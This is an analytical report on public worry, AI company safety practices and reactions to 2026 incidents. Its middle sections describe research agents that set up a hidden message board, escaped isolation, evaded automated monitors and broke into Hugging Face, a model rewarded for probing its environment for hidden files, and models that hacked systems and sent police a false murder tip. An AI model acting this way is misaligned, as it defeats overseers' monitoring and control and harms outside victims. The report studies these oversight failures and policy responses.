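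Experience can teach people about some of the risks of AI. A translator knows whether she has lost clients to AI, and someone who has shared a fake photograph learns to be more suspicious of the next one. Nobody has lived through AI permanently escaping human control, so people can judge that risk only from others' warnings and the fact that it hasn't happened. Worry about jobs can therefore rise for good reasons while worry about control stays the same, and a survey question about AI in general will show only that people have become more worried. Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 that worry about job losses was growing, so jobs probably account for a good part of the concern in its survey series.

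Warnings that AI could threaten humanity don't seem to distract people from its more immediate harms. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People worried more about immediate problems such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings.

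### Polls after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew's latest survey finished on 28 June, so it can't show how the break-in affected worry about AI. Roser's comparison appeared in November but uses the same June figures from Pew. Several other pollsters asked about AI in September and October.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, reports the same order of fears, with 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That figure is compatible with the 33 per cent who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll, because people can be concerned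 about a threat without thinking it likely.

The high figure for hacking in the ABC poll may be a response to the summer, when AI agents broke into computer systems. But people could equally have been thinking of criminals who use AI, whom they feared more in the other two polls.

None of these figures has a matching one from before July, so they can't be used to measure how much the incidents changed opinion. The best sign of a change is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a survey from 18 to 21 September. In that survey, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. By then the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and people may have been reacting to these warnings, or to the political argument about them, more than to the break-in.

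Worry also differs from support for rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent backed independent safety standards for AI companies, more than were concerned about human survival. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Sixty-four per cent thought that AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Only about half of Republicans shared that view, but most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under control.

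In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought that the United States must develop it faster than China but also wanted to slow it down, so a politician could cite the poll in support of either policy. Backing a safety standard in a poll takes no effort, and it may even let people relax if they assume someone else will do the checking.

### What happened to precautions during COVID-19

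The COVID-19 pandemic gives the best record of how people respond to a danger that doesn't go away, because researchers surveyed them every few weeks and sometimes followed the same individuals. In the Understanding America Study, a panel run by the University of Southern California, fewer Americans reported staying home or avoiding visitors and restaurants as the months passed between April and November 2020, but the share wearing masks rose from a minority to a large majority. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in surveys from 14 countries, where people kept less distance from others over time but wore masks more.

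If people had simply got used to the virus, we would expect them to have stopped both distancing and wearing masks. Effort explains the difference better, because staying away from friends gets harder every week, while wearing a mask becomes a habit. Policy also played a part, since governments lifted stay-at-home orders during this period and, in many places, began to require masks. British surveys from the first year of the pandemic also found that people who saw more risk reported taking more precautions, so worry and caution were loosely connected.

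AI users may behave similarly. Not typing a password into a chatbot takes no effort and could become automatic. Reading 400 lines of AI-written code takes an afternoon, so programmers will probably stop doing that first, however worried they are. This fits the evidence on code review, where the overloaded reviewers described earlier approved more changes without comment although they were no less wary of AI's work.

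The comparison with AI has serious limits. During the pandemic, daily counts of cases and deaths constantly reminded people that the danger was real, and many knew someone who had been ill. Vaccination and earlier infections later made the disease less deadly for most people, so much of the relaxation was sensible. With AI, the worry is that the hazard will rise with each generation of systems while the everyday signs of danger stay mild. People afraid of the virus could also protect themselves by staying at home, but no private precaution would protect them from a catastrophe that starts in a company's data centre.

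### How worry can rise while care falls

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is alarmed about AI but has no AI system to check, so his alarm can't lead to vigilance. People who do have AI systems to check are a small part of any national sample.

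Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of whom supervise AI agents, and everyone starts the year rating their worry about AI at 5 out of 10. By December, the 80 who don't work with agents have read about break-ins and lay-offs linked to AI, and their worry has risen to 7. The 20 supervisors have had a good year with their agents, so their worry has fallen to 3. They check the agents' work half as much as before and catch fewer mistakes, which nobody else at the firm is in a position to catch. Yet the firm's average worry has risen from 5 to 6.2.

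The same split can occur in one person. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said that AI was bad for society and 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally, so at least 7 per cent must have said both. Someone in this group might want strict laws for AI companies and still accept whatever their own assistant writes, because they don't see that assistant as part of the danger.

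## How AI developers have treated their own warning signs

The people best placed to notice a dangerous AI work for the few companies that build the most capable models. In 2026, some of them saw warning signs and carried on, as NASA's staff did for years with the O-rings. How similar the two cases are depends on why the AI companies carried on.

### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues, who applied Diane Vaughan's idea to Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, argue that AI companies work under the same conditions. They describe four mechanisms that recur in studies of such accidents:

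1. Production pressure: a schedule or a rival makes safety work look like delay, until people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
2. False assurance from prior success: people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
3. Structural secrecy: news of a danger doesn't reach the people who make the decisions, because the work is split among teams that report to different managers. Nobody has to hide anything.
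4. Erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to trust the companies they regulate and stop checking for themselves.

In AI, they say, the pressure comes from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China. Each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next one. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, so a worrying test result may not affect the decision to release a model. The companies also write, run and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did safety analysis for the FAA.

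Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in some ways worse placed than NASA was. None of the companies is much more than a decade old, and all four mechanisms affect them at once. The properties that matter in a model are also much harder to measure than those of an O-ring, which an engineer can take out and examine.

Most of this evidence describes conditions in which people might drift, and many firms race their rivals without serious harm. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof, because the full record of such a drift exists only after a disaster. They say the evidence also fits "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". AI companies are also far more aware of the dangers than NASA was, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

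The paper suggests studying the testimony of former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. According to the paper, several such accounts describe standards eroding through releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. That is close to the worry that safe experience makes people less careful, and it comes from insiders. But employees who were happy with the company's caution had no reason to resign and speak out, so a collection of these accounts would lean toward criticism.

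### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows outsiders in unusual detail how a company handled its own warning signs. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had set up most of this work to keep the agents from using the internet or talking to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. That was more than a month before the server crash that first drew the staff's attention, according to the newspaper account quoted earlier.

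On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded and crashed the server. Staff opened a security incident, repaired the server and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Within days the agents had set up another board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

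Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

One team had seen the agents break the rules in May, but the people who dealt with the crash in July didn't know what it meant. This is good evidence of structural secrecy. Something similar happened at NASA, where headquarters saw only a shortened analysis of the O-rings.

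The evidence of false assurance is weaker. Fixing a fault and restarting the tests looks like NASA's habit of fixing what it could and flying again. But Axios does not report why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, so we can't tell whether they had got used to such alerts, misread this one or wanted to avoid a delay. Hindsight also makes the alert look clearer than it was. If, for example, staff had handled 200 alerts that month and 199 had been harmless, letting a test continue would usually have been right. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

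OpenAI already had a precaution that might have prevented the attack. It used other AI systems to read the reasoning its models write out as they work and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused this monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work, internal use of its best models and the training of new ones. It did not run the monitors on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

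Narayanan and Kapoor also say in AI as Normal Technology that known methods would have prevented the attack. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it used to monitor these tests and stopped after some quiet years. The lack of monitoring still counts as complacency in the sense used here, because the models had become more dangerous and the checks on these tests had not caught up.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it also found that the model had probed its environment and looked for hidden files more and more often as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which can teach a model to repeat them. Nobody had acted on this trend. Unlike NASA's engineers, who knew about the O-ring damage all along, OpenAI seems to have found the trend only when it investigated the attack.

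Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases were the three break-ins mentioned earlier, in tests going back to April. An accident at one company may have led others to look harder at their own records, as happens in aviation.

The outside investigation was much narrower than those in aviation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine only the part of the attack from 7 to 13 July, so what we know about the signs in May and June comes from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the outside investigators found the agents had evaded automated checks at both companies but had put less effort into avoiding humans. This suggests a person who looked at the right records had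 a fair chance of noticing. The article adds that European law requires companies to report serious incidents only for models they have put on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

METR says a thorough investigation would need far more access. According to The Decoder, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

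### Do safety policies follow evidence or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that would help distinguish learning from normalization, using the safety policies that AI companies publish and often revise. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety and should strengthen or clarify the policy's thresholds. If it is normalizing, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, use increasingly permissive language, and include firmer provisions for adjusting to what rivals do. They leave the test for others to carry out.

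Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each list dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the precautions the company would then take. The companies have revised these documents.

| Date | Company | What changed | Stated reason | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Up to six months between rounds of tests, instead of three | To avoid rushed tests | Anthropic had finished a round three days late |
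| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | May release "high risk" models with safeguards, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases one without them | Safety will depend more on real-world safeguards | Reports said OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Called a "minor revision" | Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time |
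| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds manipulation as a risk and oversees internal use more widely | To stay ahead of emerging risks | OpenAI had moved manipulation out of its framework in April |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pledge to pause, adds risk reports and a safety roadmap | Competition and a lack of regulation | Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold |
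| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | Tracks some risks earlier and tightens security | To act before a risk becomes critical | Anthropic had dropped its pledge |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Begins a rewrite to cover training as well as release | Models' growing abilities | The Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is close to what the paper predicts for normalization. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. But The Decoder says OpenAI would adjust its requirements in this way only if the overall level of risk did not rise, and would start publishing reports on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes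 the requirements as stronger.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost says Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, the kind of provision Barkett and colleagues told researchers to look for.

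*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place. Users of the models on sale in February therefore lost nothing. Anthropic did drop a promise about what it would do if a later model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and the concern that safe experience makes people less careful is about those later models.

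Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the story about the falling chart and has since joined Anthropic, argued for the change. Karnofsky thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In his story, the person with the reassuring chart says that a less cautious competitor would build the system first. Karnofsky might answer that this can be true whoever says it, and that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. That is a serious argument, but every company in the race could make it equally well.

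The paper's test may not measure normalization, though, because it looks for revisions that follow rivals' moves. Suppose one lorry firm lets its drivers skip rest breaks because nobody has crashed in five years, and another does so because a rival that skips them is taking its customers. Only the first firm has normalized anything in Vaughan's sense, since the second may know that tired drivers crash. The test would mostly catch the second. By its own account, Anthropic was like the second firm in February 2026, and it didn't say that a quiet period had shown the pause to be unnecessary.

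The October 2024 revision is closer to normalization in the strict sense. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests that the policy named, left out some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and did not design one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. NASA also moved its limits after the evidence had passed them. But a late test is less serious than a damaged O-ring, and Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, since rushed tests can miss things. It also published the lapses itself. Still, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests when a few extra days would have covered the delay.

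Neither learning nor copying rivals explains the timing of two other Anthropic changes very well. In May 2025 the company removed skilled employees who might steal a model from the list of people its security must be able to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that security standard. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In both cases the company loosened a rule just as the rule was about to become a burden. This may be a coincidence, and the February announcement also added a precaution. Anthropic began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its best models without waiting for them to cross the threshold.

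Google DeepMind is the best evidence against a general loosening of safety policies. It did not loosen its framework after OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs, as it should have if companies just followed their rivals. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, it added harmful manipulation to the framework five months after OpenAI had moved that risk into its terms of service. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the change for Google DeepMind, presented it as part of an evidence-based approach. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the 2026 version tracks some risks before they reach the critical level and sets a higher standard of security against misuse. But a stricter policy is easier to write than to follow, and the company hasn't had to explain a public accident like OpenAI's.

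The timing of a policy revision is also weak evidence of what prompted it, because competitors release models so often. If rivals released important models at random, about one a month, about 63 per cent of all dates would have a rival's release in the preceding 30 days (1 − e⁻¹). Most revisions would then seem to follow a competitor's move even if nobody at the company had noticed it. Safety news is also frequent. With only three companies and a dozen or so substantial revisions, researchers would learn more by comparing what each company said internally before a revision with what it published afterwards, but they would need access to the companies' records.

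### Pauses and delays since July

The companies' conduct after the attack looks much more like learning. OpenAI stopped its most capable models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let the work resume in stages. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It expanded the monitoring that had missed the agents and made it compulsory whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

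The clearest comparison is between two incidents at OpenAI in which agents got around their isolation, the second of which drew a far stronger response. In late June, staff who learned that agents were using a forbidden message board let the test continue. On 20 September, another model in training got limited access to the internet, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The September escape showed that the defences OpenAI had strengthened in August still had a gap.

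OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Barkett and colleagues recommend very similar measures because they put the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. They also recommend that the power to halt a model be independent of the managers who want to ship it. OpenAI falls short of this, saying only that its safety advisers and a board committee "may" review these decisions.

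Not all of the developers' practices became stricter. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company released another model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers, to help them find and fix security flaws. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI had promised to release nothing rated above medium. The two ratings are not quite comparable, since the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new rating describes what a model can do. But people who read that framework at the time would probably not have expected a "critical" product by 2026.

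Anthropic went further in that it slowed down without having had a new accident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so someone who had read only its written policy would have expected it not to pause.

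The delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it may also have benefits. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, so we can't be sure the announcement caused the rise. If investors reward caution, competition needn't push companies to rush. But investors may reward it less after a year in which no AI has broken into anything.

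Zvi is less impressed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate for what it is trying to build. He also thinks Amodei has to believe that good management can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify taking part in the race. On this view, a six-week delay is real but doesn't make Anthropic's practices adequate. The disagreement is again about future systems, and nothing that happened in 2026 can settle it.

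Outside checks have also grown. Since November, researchers from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have worked inside OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication of the results. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These arrangements are an improvement, but the companies chose them and could end them.

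All of these measures are less than a year old, and most date from after July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the bigger test will be whether OpenAI makes its emergency safeguards permanent. It quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. That expense is easy to justify a month after an attack. If the monitors work and the agents behave, OpenAI will keep paying for them with no visible benefit, and somebody will eventually ask whether it needs them.

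## How the public, press and governments reacted to the 2026 incidents

For years, writers on AI disagreed about whether people would take much notice if an AI escaped its makers' control while it was still too weak to do great damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they broke into Hugging Face, so the reaction over the next five months is a test of those views.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expected little reaction. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that people met the early warning signs with "a collective shrug". They predict that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news", and that after that it will be an old story. Two months after the attack, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that the reaction was "fierce" even though the harm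 was relatively small.

### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism partly on the story of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was widely ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that every alarm about AI goes the same way. The most easily alarmed person raises it too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the AI of the day doesn't justify it. When the technology later improves, it is hard to raise the alarm again because everyone remembers it as foolish.

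Suppose each observer will sound the alarm once AI reaches some level of danger between 0 and 100, and that these levels are spread evenly at random. On average, the first alarm comes at level 50 with one observer, 10 with nine, and 1 with 99. The more people watch AI, the sooner the first alarm tends to come, however dangerous AI really is.

How people react after the first alarm is harder to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in science fiction, a machine that claims to have feelings has crossed a bright red line. In reality, the first machines to make the claim had learned to imitate human writing, so people had good reason to doubt them. They call this a "dull reddish-brown line", and argue that companies and governments get used to ignoring such claims and continue to do so as the evidence gets stronger. They expect the same with AIs that deceive people or try to escape, since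 early cases happened in contrived tests and involved systems that threatened nobody.

People who distrust tornado warnings have usually seen them turn out wrong. The Lemoine effect is different because people were right to dismiss the first warning, and their mistake is applying the same verdict to a much more capable system. Trust in an earlier system can carry over in the same way.

The ridicule of Lemoine's claims in 2022 didn't make it impossible to raise the question of AI consciousness again, though. In April 2025, less than three years after he went public, Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, including whether they might be conscious. One company's programme doesn't mean that society takes the question seriously.

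### The record from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies publish an open letter | No |
| 4 September | State lawmakers call on AI companies to agree on a pace of development | No |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | No, he asked for answers by letter |
| 23 September | Two members of Congress unveil a bill to ban superintelligence | No, Congress had not passed it |
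| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | No, it is voluntary |
| 15 October | News breaks that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, they must hand over documents |
| 3 November | Voters pass over 40 measures to restrict data centres | Yes, but the measures concern data centres |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive outlines possible legislation | No |

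The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out a week after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and Meta declined to comment.

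Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare a way to slow down but were not yet calling for a slowdown. People who thought it was too early to act could therefore sign, which helps explain why the letter drew so many signatures and why companies still racing each other could endorse it without giving anything up.

The state lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies to set up a pacing agreement immediately, though they had no power to make them do it.

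Republican US senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called it "reckless" that the company had kept testing after it detected rogue behaviour. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models' risks.

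Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls the inquiry a "mild concession" to growing opposition. It says House members had already asked OpenAI to hand over its internal logs of the attack by 24 August, and that a week after the deadline they had received only some of them. The Associated Press says Congress has also done little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer.

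The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies supported the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

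On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that, according to the Associated Press (AP), covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The AP also reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The vow isn't binding, but he can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both houses, so it matters more than most of the letters.

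The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than Congress. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies, and its subpoenas became public two weeks later. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. It can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when they failed to protect customers' data. So far, though, the two companies only have to answer questions, not change how they build or test their models.

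Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions the subpoenas alongside a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general had filed against OpenAI the day before. The News International reports that the lawsuit concerns young people's safety and mental health, so counting every action against an AI company after July would overstate the reaction to the escaped agents.

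### Did attention grow or fade?

Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories that would show whether each incident got more or less coverage than the last. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, is a poor substitute. Its entries had reached number 1,697 by mid-September, but they are numbered in the order editors add them, and editors often add old cases. Entry 1,690 concerns a Kansas police officer whose arrest made the news in 2022, and entry 1,691 concerns a knife attack in Zurich in 2024. A busy month in the database may therefore only reflect when editors added cases. Many entries are also about people misusing AI, such as by creating fake sexual images, and have nothing to do with agents that escape.

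Even a reliable count of incidents would not measure attention. If companies disclosed twice as many break-ins in October as in September but newspapers wrote the same number of stories, each break-in would get half as much coverage on average. An editor could call that fading interest, even though readers would see as much bad news about AI as before.

The best evidence on attention concerns people's warnings rather than incidents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023, and says none of the earlier ones had quite the same effect. Those included the 2024 departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist,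 who was much better known than Coxon.

If the Lemoine effect were strong, the fifth warning should have drawn less attention than the first. It drew more, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. But Coxon spoke two months after a real attack and two months before an election, and either could have made people listen. More than 1,100 others in the industry had also signed the July letter before he spoke, so he didn't look like a lone eccentric, as Lemoine had.

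Later incidents may be getting less attention. Engadget reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. It mentions both in a single sentence of an article about the subpoenas. A year earlier, the false tip would probably have made headlines of its own. But one article is weak evidence, and the same paragraph gives OpenAI's larger break-ins hardly more space.

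Overall, the prediction that the next escape attempt wouldn't be news was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares did allow for a stronger reaction, writing that a warning would have to be much more blatant than the early ones to have a major effect. An attack on a real company was more blatant than a contrived test. They also said that the world might respond in misguided and confused ways, or too late, but those possibilities cover most of what could happen, so that part of their forecast is hard to refute.

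### Why small accidents can cause great alarm

*The Social Amplification of Risk*, a 1988 paper by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, proposes a framework to explain why people worry a lot about some hazards that experts consider minor, and very little about others that experts consider serious. The paper compares news of a danger to a signal that passes through a series of stations. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours choose what to pass on and how to describe it, so each can make the signal stronger or weaker. It tends to get stronger when there is a lot of news, when experts contradict each other, or when the story is dramatic. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product, suing its maker or demanding new rules. The consequences can spread from the victims to the company, then to its whole industry and even to other technologies.

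The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows how strongly people can react to an accident that releases little radiation. Official estimates put the average dose to people living nearby below that of a chest X-ray. Two days after the accident began, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left, far more than he had advised. Officials had contradicted each other about what was happening, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident.

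The alarm lasted for decades. The plant's second reactor, which the accident had not damaged, stayed shut until 1985. US regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident doesn't fully explain this, because American utilities had already been ordering far fewer reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected.

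Several things made the attack on Hugging Face a stronger warning signal. It had a real victim, and outside investigators published further details weeks later. Employees, state lawmakers and senators also gave warnings. The consequences spread beyond OpenAI, as other companies disclosed break-ins by their own models.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face attack. No single company can switch off a model that people run on their own computers. But the demonstration had no victim and no company to blame, and it drew a much weaker reaction in Washington than the Hugging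 Face attack did.

The framework is weak at predicting reactions. It treats a mild reaction as a weakened signal and a fierce one as a strengthened signal, so it can describe either outcome after the event. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a true level of danger to compare with the alarm. People could measure the radiation at Three Mile Island, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI agents, so nobody can say how much of the alarm in 2026 was excessive.

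### The case that people are too alarmed

Some writers think alarm about AI was already excessive before 2026. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* treats Lemoine's claim about LaMDA as an early example of extreme rhetoric, which it argues can push politicians into strict rules that discourage or prevent useful inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the claim as a warning that came too early. Both accounts agree that Lemoine was wrong, but they disagree about whether people learned too little from the episode or read too much into it.

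CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* suggests that fears of AI catastrophe are modeled on nuclear war. A few decades ago, a war with thousands of nuclear weapons would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and missiles could reach their targets in less than 40 minutes. The paper argues that no other technology ever built could cause such a catastrophe, and that people have since imagined other catastrophes with nuclear war as the template. This is a good reason not to assume that every new technology could end the world. It is a weaker answer to people who fear a machine that nobody has built yet, because the argument covers only existing technologies.

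According to AI as Normal Technology, security specialists mostly blamed the companies after the attack for neglecting basic precautions and did not think AI had reached a new milestone in hacking. On this view, people could learn little from the attack about how capable AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, but they think the methods that would have stopped this attack might not stop more capable agents.

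Too much alarm can also do harm. After Three Mile Island, the United States kept burning coal in place of some of the nuclear power it might have built, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Overreacting to AI might similarly delay useful medicines. But the case against overreacting was strong for nuclear power because engineers had a good idea of how bad an accident could be and how often one might happen, whereas people disagree about both for AI.

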